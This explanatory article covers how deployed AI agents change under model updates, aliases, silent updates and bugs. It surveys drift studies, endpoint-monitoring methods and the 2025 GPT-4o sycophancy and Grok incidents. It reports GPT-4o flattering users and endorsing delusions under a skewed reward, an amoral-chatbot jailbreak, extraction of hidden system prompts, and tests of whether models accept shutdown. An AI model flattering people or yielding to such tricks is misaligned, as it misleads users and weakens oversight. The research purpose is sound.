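# Model updates and continual learning in deployed AI agents: how a change of version can be mistaken for a change of intent

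## How a deployed agent can change while its name stays the same

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts on someone's behalf, for example by ordering stock, writing code, answering customers or bargaining with other agents. It usually has a provider, the company that trains or serves the model, and an operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. Either can change its part of the agent overnight while the agent keeps its name, address and track record. The agent's counterpart, meaning a person or another agent that deals with it regularly, then sees different behaviour and has to guess the cause.

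Suppose a mail-order company has a purchasing agent that buys cardboard boxes from a packaging firm's sales agent. For eight months the sales agent has held every quoted price for two days and warned of low stock before taking an order. Neither habit is in the contract, but the purchasing agent relies on both. It no longer asks for rival quotes, and it keeps only a few days' boxes in reserve. One night the provider moves the sales agent to a newer model. On Tuesday the sales agent quotes a price and raises it three hours later. On Thursday it accepts an order for 4,000 boxes, but only 2,500 arrive. Its messages still come from the same address and are as polite as before, and nobody has mentioned an update.

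Nobody at the packaging firm intended any of this. The firm's standing instructions may include the line "keep quotes current", which the old model interpreted as a reminder to check the price list each morning and the new one interprets as an order to reprice every hour. The purchasing agent's records show only that a reliable partner broke its word twice in a week.

### The parts of a deployed agent

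The model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a given text. A checkpoint is the saved state of those weights at one moment of training. New weights can change almost anything about the agent, including what it knows, how literally it takes instructions and how readily it gives way in a negotiation. The wrapper is everything around the model that makes it an agent, such as instructions, tools, memory and control code. A counterpart can inspect neither the weights nor the wrapper. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) notes that an agent calling another agent has only the other's advertisement and responses to go on.

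Changes to the wrapper alone can make an agent seem like a different one. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long waits made the screen seem frozen. On March 26, it shipped a change to the agent's working memory that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep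 replies short to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message, and this made the agent's code worse. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a patchy general decline, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from the usual complaints.

Tools are the programs an agent can call, such as a stock database. Since October 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), operators using the company's service for running agents can replace an agent's tool list mid-session. A sales agent that lost its stock lookup this way might promise boxes the firm doesn't have, even though its model and instructions are unchanged. Changes to an agent's long-term memory can also change its behavior. If a two-day price guarantee is recorded only in the agent's notes from earlier deals, clearing those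 notes ends the guarantee.

There may also be safety filters between the counterpart and the model, and a router that decides which model handles a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes filters (smaller AI systems) that watch for restricted biology tasks and pass such requests from Fable 5 to another model, Opus 5, which has less biological ability. According to Anthropic's help pages, this switching is on by default, and the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. So a counterpart's own attachment could trigger a switch. If the filters mistook a printing ink's safety data sheet for a chemistry request, a different model would carry on the conversation.

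The same weights don't always give the same answer, even under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or a piece of one). Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same checkpoints in two 16-bit number formats that round differently and got different outputs. When the two best tokens nearly tie, rounding can reverse their order, and because every later token depends on the earlier ones, one changed token can change the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces similar divergences to the type and number of processors and to how many requests the provider handles together. A provider might alter any of these to save money without thinking of it as changing the model. Mostly this won't matter, but it could for an agent that is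 close to the line between "accept" and "decline".

### Aliases, snapshots and silent updates

Operators request a model by name, but the name may not always refer to the same model. A snapshot is one fixed, dated release of a model. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot, so software that requests the alias gets the new model without being changed. OpenAI updated the model behind its alias chat-latest four times between June and November 2026. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tracked DeepSeek's model name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

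A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme in between. Anthropic promises not to change a snapshot's weights, but warns in the same document that the router, the safety filters and the software that picks tokens can still change, occasionally with small visible effects.

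Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that affects behaviour and that no public disclosure ties to a named version and a date. This includes unannounced changes to safety filters as well as new weights. The definition excludes updates that are disclosed this way, but counterparts can miss those too. Providers vary a good deal in how much they disclose, and the sales agent's provider may have announced the update to developers, as OpenAI did on January 13, 2026, when it pointed several aliases at new snapshots and listed the old ones for anyone who wanted to stay on them. The purchasing agent still wouldn't know about the update, because it doesn't know which model the sales agent runs on and so doesn't know whose announcements to read.

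### Releases, continual learning and faults

Researchers use the term behavioural drift for a change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same kind of input. The term refers to the measurable change, whatever its cause. The cause matters to a counterpart dealing with the system because it determines how far they can still rely on the evidence they have already gathered.

A discrete release changes an agent on a known date. Observations from before that date describe the old version, and an unknown part of them still applies to the new one. In continual learning, an agent keeps changing from experience after deployment, in its weights or its stored memory, with no single date of change. Old evidence therefore loses its value gradually, or quickly for a coding agent whose provider retrains it every few hours. An agent can also change because of an unintended fault. Repairing the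 fault may restore the old behaviour, in which case the old record becomes a good guide again. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired image reading in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, models it had released three days before. A counterpart that gave up on an agent because of that bug would have been judging it by a defect that lasted at most three days.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

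The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game theory model for a relationship like the one between the two trading agents. Each of the two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. Here, cooperation might mean that the supplier honours its quotes and the purchaser doesn't use them to pressure a rival. The first number in each cell is the purchaser's payoff.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
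|---|---|---|
| **Purchaser cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Purchaser defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection scores higher whatever the other player does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Defection can score lower when the game is repeated. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known strategy for the repeated game, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then cooperates scores 5 and then 0, while a player who cooperates in both rounds scores 6 in total. Against a partner who always defects, cooperation scores 0. The best strategy therefore depends on the partner's rule, which the player can't see and has to infer.

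That inference produces an opponent model, a working theory of how another agent chooses its actions. Despite the name, the other agent can be a partner. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines such a model as a function that takes in some of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the other agent's next action or its goals. Early methods assumed that the other agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, stays fixed. An agent with a fixed policy can still respond to what others do. Tit-for-tat, for example, reacts to every move the other player makes, but the rule it follows never changes.

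Assuming that the other agent has a fixed strategy is convenient because every past round is then evidence about that strategy, and the estimate keeps improving. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, counts the other player's past moves and treats their frequencies as that player's strategy. Without the assumption, the modeller must also predict changes, which Albrecht and Stone call "notoriously difficult", since there is hardly any limit on what another agent may do in future. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this difficulty *policy drift* when all the agents are updating at once.

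When the policy does change, the assumption can lead a player to overestimate or underestimate the partner's cooperation. If a partner cooperates for 200 rounds and then defects ten times in a row, a player who simply counts past moves will still put the partner's rate of cooperation at 95 per cent. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an opponent that mostly defects and then switches to tit-for-tat. A player who had learned to defect against the old policy would go on defecting and miss the chance to cooperate.

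Strategies that retaliate immediately can also prolong the harm from a single defection. Suppose both trading agents play tit-for-tat and the update causes the supplier to defect once. The purchaser copies the defection in the next round, the supplier copies that, and they continue to take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 points a round each instead of 3. Another unintended defection at the wrong moment locks them both into defecting, for 1 point each a round. The purchaser loses three points once from the update itself, but the retaliation lowers both agents' average score for as long as it continues.

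A counterpart that reasons more carefully can do even worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchaser trades once a day and considers two theories. Either the supplier is honest and defects by mistake in one round out of a hundred, or it is a patient cheat that behaves just as well until a day of the year chosen in advance, then defects every time. The odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of honesty. Then the supplier defects three times in a row, unprovoked. The chance of this is one in a million for an honest supplier and one in 365 for a cheat, which only had to have picked that particular day. The odds now favour the cheat by nearly three to one. The arithmetic is correct, but the purchaser never considered the true explanation, that the supplier's model had been replaced. Albrecht and Stone warn that such calculations rank only the theories a modeller has thought of, and can assign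 all the probability to one that is badly wrong. A statistical test can at least reject a theory that no longer fits, though it can't explain why the behaviour changed.

Misattribution here means explaining a change in behaviour by the wrong cause, especially by hostile intent when the cause was an update. The usual notion of change in opponent modelling may encourage this mistake. Albrecht and Stone describe the other agent as adapting to what it has observed, so a modeller looks for the cause inside the interaction, such as something the purchaser did last week or something the supplier has learned about how far it can push the purchaser, and may overlook a model update, which comes from outside the interaction.

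### What a reputation score measures

A reputation system does for many counterparts roughly what an opponent model does for one. It records outcomes under an agent's identity, such as completed orders, ratings and failed checks, and combines them into a score that strangers can check before dealing with the agent. In the version Mittal proposes for networks of agents, real outcomes update the score, and an agent can also gain some standing when trusted agents vouch for it. This gives operators a reason to keep their agents honest, since a successful bluff loses them business later. But the score combines the results of every model, prompt and tool that has operated under the same name. If an operator replaces the model after 400 good orders and the next two go badly, a simple success rate falls only from 100 to 99.5 per cent, because nearly all the evidence comes from the old model.

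### Capability and disposition

A change of capability is a change in what an agent can do. A change of disposition is a change in what it tends to do with the abilities it has. The image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna affected capability. Disposition is the main concern of documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision of August 18 that covers, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. (Revising the document doesn't by itself alter any model that is already running.)

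Counterparts care about changes in both an agent's abilities and its priorities, because either can lead to the same short delivery. If a sales agent has become worse at reading stock tables, the purchaser can ask the warehouse for confirmation and carry on. If it now puts the supplier's margin ahead of its promises, a confirmation from the same agent gives little assurance, and the purchaser needs a written guarantee or a second supplier. Each kind of change can also be mistaken for the other. For example, a more capable model with exactly its predecessor's priorities may notice that the contract never mentioned a two-day price guarantee and stop giving one, which would look to the purchaser like a change in priorities.

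## The same model name tested months apart, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the monitors of 2026

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The same confusion between ability and tendency affected the first widely discussed measurement of a changing model. In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse since its March release, and OpenAI denied degrading it. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI had openly dated the snapshots, so the study compared known releases rather than discovering a silent update.

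The result that drew most of the attention came when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It answered correctly 97.6 per cent of the time in March and 2.4 per cent in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version did the arithmetic, and a typical answer listed the divisors to check and then said, without checking, that none of them worked. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that a model gets its abilities from pre-training, which takes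 months and isn't repeated by the provider. Fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, affects which of those abilities the model displays. They therefore expected behaviour to change a lot between snapshots and ability to change little, and they found nothing in the paper that contradicted this.

They had a similar complaint about the programming test. Chen and colleagues had sent each reply, unedited, to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a site for practising programming. The June version put three backticks before and after its code, which makes code display neatly in a chat window but stops it from running. The judge failed these replies whether or not the program inside was right.

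The revised paper dealt with both points. It added 500 composite numbers to the primes and scored the code a second time after removing the text around it. It also added several new tasks. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84% | 51% |
| Code that ran as delivered and passed | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed once stripped of other text | 52% | 70% |
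| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Medical exam questions, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step research questions, exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The code result fully supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the June version wrote better code. The primes result supports them only partly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on equal numbers of primes and composites, which fits the June version's 51 per cent. The March version's 84 per cent is too high for that. If it still recognised 97.6 per cent of the primes, it must also have recognised about 70 per cent of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as checking the last digit, which may be why the March version did so much worse in their test.

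Another task in the revised paper, in which Chen and colleagues asked the models to count the "happy" numbers in a range, gives a better idea of what had changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. (For example, 19 gives 82, then 68, then 100, then 1.) When GPT-4 was told to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6 per cent in March to 35.2 per cent in June. Without that instruction, it rose slightly, from 27 to 32 per cent. The June version was therefore no worse at answering directly, but it barely benefited from being told to reason step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same thing with primes, where the June version ignored the instruction and answered yes or no.

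The replies to sensitive questions show a change of disposition. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer of them in June, and its average reply shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 because it had stopped explaining its refusals. It also better resisted a popular trick that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, answering 31 per cent of the questions instead of 78. Without the trick, GPT-3.5 answered more of the questions than before, rising from 2 to 8 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but to a user, a polite assistant would have seemed to become curt.

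The last row of the table concerns an agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia. Its control code could read replies only in a fixed format. In one March example, GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, and the agent returned an error message. Someone who used that agent in both months could easily have concluded that it had learned to do research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of change matters in practice. It can break a customer's software even when the model could still do the job with a different prompt.

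A repeat test also has to measure how much a model's answers vary between runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8 per cent of the questions and two runs of the June version on 7 per cent, while 27 per cent of the opinions changed between March and June. Average scores can hide such changes. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

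### Later tests of one name

Tu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, tested ChatGPT repeatedly during the same year. Its scores changed sharply between March and April and again between June and July. On a reading-comprehension test, for example, its score fell from 58 to 48 between March and April, then stayed about the same in May. One would expect this pattern if the provider replaced the model now and then and left it alone in between.

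A more recent test, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a reversal in something closer to character, a chatbot's tendency to encourage delusions. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who, for example, brought up a vaccine conspiracy or showed the first signs of mania, and talked to the chatbot for 20 turns. Graders checked each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as fact. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. In mid-August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, the model behind the name gpt-5-chat-latest scored about ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for helpful behaviour. In early October, with the same 14 opening messages, the helpful score was higher by a similar factor.

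Those two figures come from an AI grader. Human graders read only the October conversations and found a smaller margin, 5.05 points of helpful behaviour per turn against 1.95 of harmful. The August conversations came from the SpiralBench benchmark and the October ones from Kirgis and colleagues' adaptation of it. This difference in set-up probably explains little of the reversal, because GPT-4o was tested in both and scored about the same each time.

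Kirgis and colleagues write that the model's version stayed the same between the two tests, but the name gpt-5-chat-latest can't establish that. OpenAI describes it as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the obvious explanation for the improvement is a newer snapshot. Anyone who had rejected the model in August because of this test would, by October, have been avoiding it for faults it now showed to a lesser degree.

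A repeat test should access the model the same way as the original test. In October, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the interface for programs, as it did in the ChatGPT window, and it suggested outside help about a fortieth as often. ChatGPT can add its own instructions, filters and routing to the model. A tester who used the API in one month and the chat window in the next could mistake the effect of these additions for a model update.

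Results from a dated snapshot can change over time, though it ought to be steadier than an alias. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on September 14, 2025, and again exactly a year later. The model played an investor deciding whether to fund a startup and how much to give. Each run consisted of 5,400 requests with the same business pitch, in which only the founder's name and university varied. Both times the model gave more to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, but in 2026 this premium was about a fifth smaller.

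The two prompt files are identical to the byte, so the questions hadn't changed. But Facchini didn't record in 2025 which model the server reported using, and treats a change on OpenAI's side as an interpretation, not an established cause. OpenAI may have changed its filters or serving software, which Anthropic warns can happen with its own models even when a model snapshot is fixed. Facchini had also tested three other models in 2025 but couldn't repeat those tests, because two of the providers had since retired their models and the company hosting the third had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

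### An effect that fell to exactly zero

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, describes a much larger change, also in a dated snapshot. In the experiment, an agent learned from the verdicts of an AI judge. In each round the agent picked one of 11 prompting strategies, such as "solve step by step" or "use analogies", and a model answered a task in that style. The judge, the GPT-4o snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, compared the answer with one written in a standard style. If it preferred the agent's answer, the agent became a little more likely to pick that strategy again, and otherwise a little less likely.

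Liu wanted to know whether habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. One copy of the agent practised only on visual tasks (described in words) and finished with a list of strategy weights, w_V. Another copy practised on text tasks first and on visual tasks afterwards, and finished with the weights w_TV. The measured effect is the distance between the two lists, relative to the size of the first:

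γ = ‖w_TV − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖

A value of zero means that the earlier practice left no trace. In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.176, with values from 0.738 to 1.741. In June, eight runs of the same protocol all gave exactly zero. Liu checked the protocol and the snapshot's name and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

The gap is too large to be luck. By Liu's statistical test, the odds of a gap this large arising by chance are under one in ten thousand. But the test doesn't show the cause, which could be in Liu's own program, the reseller api2d that passed its requests on, or OpenAI's servers.

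The exact zero is a reason to suspect a fault. The agent picks its strategies at random and the answers vary too, so even two copies with the same history should end with slightly different weights. If an update had changed how GPT-4o judged the answers, the weights would have moved to different values. Even a random judge, which Liu used as a baseline, left the weights clearly uneven, at 0.716 on an index where zero means that all of them are equal. The simplest explanation for two copies finishing with identical weights, eight times out of eight, is that the weights never moved. That could happen if the reseller returned errors, or replies that Liu's program couldn't read, and the program skipped the update each time.

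Other results in the paper suggest the same thing. A separate test with GPT-4o ended with exactly equal weights and an accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded it as a data artifact. Judges from two other companies also produced exact zeros, one in 83 per cent of its runs and the other in 97 per cent. Liu suggests that the second judge may have been too weak to tell the answers apart. A bug common to all the runs would explain the zeros at least as well.

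The strongest evidence against a lasting update is that the effect returned on June 27, when Liu ran the same snapshot through another reseller, DMXAPI. It averaged 1.254 over five runs, with no zeros. If OpenAI had silently changed the snapshot, it must have changed it back within weeks, or the two resellers must have been serving different models. Either is possible. (It is also unclear whether Liu ever tested OpenAI's own service, since the paper calls a DMXAPI run an official replication in one place and says in another that nobody attempted one.) Still, a fault in the reseller's service or in Liu's program now looks more likely than a silent update. An update and a program fault could also have occurred together. GPT-4o may have begun to format its verdicts differently, as GPT-4 had done with code in June 2023, so that Liu's program could no longer read them. The raw text of the June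 replies would show which of these happened.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked this snapshot every hour between June and December 2025 and found no change. They also found none on the other 18 OpenAI endpoints they followed (an endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one model). This shows that a dated snapshot can stay the same for half a year, as far as a very sensitive test can detect, though it can't settle what happened in June 2026.

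### How a monitor detects a change from outside

That instrument relies on log-probabilities, which most users never see. After processing a prompt, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some providers will return the logarithms of the highest few along with the answer. These numbers show small shifts that are hard to detect in the text. If the probability that an answer begins with "Hello" falls from 60 to 55 per cent, the log-probability moves from −0.51 to −0.60. Someone who saw only the text would need well over a thousand answers from each period to be reasonably sure of noticing the change.

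The monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return. Because of rounding, the numbers that come back vary slightly from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues therefore collect several responses from each of two periods, average each token's log-probability within each period, and compute

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the earlier and later period. To find out how large S gets by chance alone, they pool all the responses, deal them at random into two groups and compute S again, many times over. If hardly any of these random splits gives a value as large as the real one, then ordinary randomness is a poor explanation and the monitor reports a change.

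To measure the error rate, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models, some with just one step of extra fine-tuning. Their method had an AUC of 0.915, meaning it gave a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs 14 cents a year. Asking the model 100 multiple-choice questions every hour would cost $332 a year and score 0.878. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that alters the model far less.

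Chauvin and colleagues set a much stricter rule for real endpoints, where a false alarm is a nuisance. They compared each block of 24 hourly responses with the next and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the monitor missed. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

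Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, return log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

These prompts are useful because of how temperature works. Temperature is the setting that governs how much chance enters into the choice of a token. If the leading token's score is higher than the runner-up's by a gap d, and the temperature is T, the model picks the leader over the runner-up with probability

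p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, each comes up half the time at any temperature. If a small update opens a gap of 0.05 between their scores, the leader's share rises to only 51 per cent at a temperature of 1, which is almost impossible to notice, but to more than 99 per cent at a temperature of 0.01. A prompt with one clear favourite, by contrast, gives the same answer at low temperature before and after any small change. Exact ties should never happen in theory, but they are common in practice because computers round the scores.

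Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that don't always get the same answer. They then send each of these 50 times to learn which tokens are tied. For each later check, they send five such prompts three times each and compare the answers with the earlier ones.

With a two-way tie, three new answers from an unchanged model will all be the same a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), so testing a single prompt would give many false alarms. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand. Missing a broken tie is much less likely, because all 50 original answers would have had to show the same token. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best other method that worked without log-probabilities cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

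On the open market, the researchers found border inputs for up to 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To exclude brief disturbances, they counted a change only if the answers had been steady for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. The change at one of them matches a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which on January 29, 2026, began sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

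Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compare whole answers instead of single tokens. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, it measures how much further the old answers are from the new ones than answers within each group are from one another. It adds up these differences and uses random reshuffling, as in log-probability tracking, to test whether the total is larger than expected by chance.

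An hourly test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm will raise about one false alarm a day. Leshin and colleagues deal with this by accumulating evidence from one test to the next. Their method resembles a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. A gambler who bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the winnings reach that level can therefore check the results every hour while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent.

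This caution makes the monitor slow to report small changes. In trials on models that Leshin and colleagues ran themselves, it detected a different model, a newer version, new serving software and a coarser number format at the next check. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, detection took 18 hourly checks. They also monitored several companies that host the same open model, Kimi K2. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was completely stable in November 2025. At DeepInfra, the monitor reported a change at nearly every check that month, so it is hard to say what a change means there.

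### From a changed model to a changed disposition

All these monitors detect shifts in an endpoint's answers, but a shift may have nothing to do with how the model treats people. In December 2025 the Stability Monitor reported a change at another host, Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably a trivial change in how the endpoint spelled out its tokens, because the probabilities had stayed the same.

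Measuring disposition takes questions about disposition. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model turns down resources that its task doesn't require, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each comes in six wordings. Another 35 questions ask for help with something harmful. An AI judge sorts the answers. Kaplan checked the instrument in much the way that a laboratory checks a scale. Two sets of answers from one unchanged model should show no difference, and they didn't. Then he fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varied the share of it that was subtly harmful, and looked at how small a shift the questions could pick up. They reliably detected a few percentage points. (They don't cover cooperation in repeated games, which researchers measure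 separately for each model generation.)

One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice had been harmful, but measurements of its internal activity showed a steady shift. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted too, in step with the share of harmful advice. So a model's disposition can change without showing in a test, then become visible months later when an operator turns down the reasoning to save money. A counterpart would then see a change of character even though the weights had stayed the same. Kaplan's questions are also recognisable as a test, and he found no sign that this affected the results but couldn't rule it out.

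An agent's behavior can also change without any monitor of its model detecting a change. If the packaging firm rewrote its sales agent's instructions, the provider's endpoint would still answer "x" as before. A filter that reacts only to certain subjects might not be triggered by "x" either. The packaging firm could run these checks, but the purchasing agent couldn't, because it has no direct access to the model. On the night of the update, a monitor might have alerted the firm within an hour or so that its model had changed. But to learn that the new model no longer held a quoted price for two days, the firm would have had to ask it for some quotes and check whether it kept to them.

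## Three changes in chatbots and how users explained them: GPT-4o, Claude and Grok in 2025

Most people who use a chatbot have no monitor watching it, so when it starts behaving differently they look for a reason themselves, often with help from other users online. In 2025 this happened on a large scale with GPT-4o, Claude and Grok. Each time the company later explained what had changed, so readers can compare the users' guesses with the company's account. Those accounts also call for some caution, since a company would usually rather admit to an accident than to a bad decision. The table includes a second Claude case, from 2026.

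| Incident | Part that changed | What users saw | What many suspected | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model weights | Flattery, support for bad ideas | A line in the system prompt | Training gave users' ratings too much influence |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Serving software | Worse answers, stray foreign characters | Deliberate degradation to save money | Three bugs |
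| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Wrapper | Forgetfulness, weaker code | A decline that Anthropic was hiding | A bad trade-off, a bug and a harmful instruction |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | An order from someone at xAI | An unauthorised edit |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplied the instructions | Antisemitic posts | A published instruction about "politically incorrect" claims | Old instructions restored by mistake |

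### GPT-4o and the flattery update

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised whatever they wrote, a habit of seeking approval that researchers call sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a reply in which it called a plan to sell excrement as a gag gift "genius". According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model also endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

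The most popular explanation was the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a "system message" that had unintended effects and had since found a fix. Willison asked for copies of the prompt from before and after the fix, and a user known for extracting hidden prompts had both. The earlier one included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". Willison described it as the cause of the sycophancy in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025).

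Others blamed training. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge cited a remark by the technology executive Mikhail Parakhin about "sycophancy RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model's weights according to people's judgments of its answers. The newsletter inferred that OpenAI had told its paid raters to reward sycophancy.

On May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to its training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the model's weights shift towards the kinds of answer that score well. The April update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons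 in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a gushing reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share w of the total score, the frank reply scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the gushing one 0.5 + 0.4w, so training favours the gushing reply once w exceeds 0.375. Two adjustments that each raised w from zero to 0.2 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would raise it to 0.4, and training would then favour the gushing reply.

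OpenAI's tests missed the problem for different reasons. The offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model before release, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage. People who enjoy flattery will approve of it in an A/B test just as they did in the training data, so this test had much the same weakness as the new reward signal.

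Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the good test results over their impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

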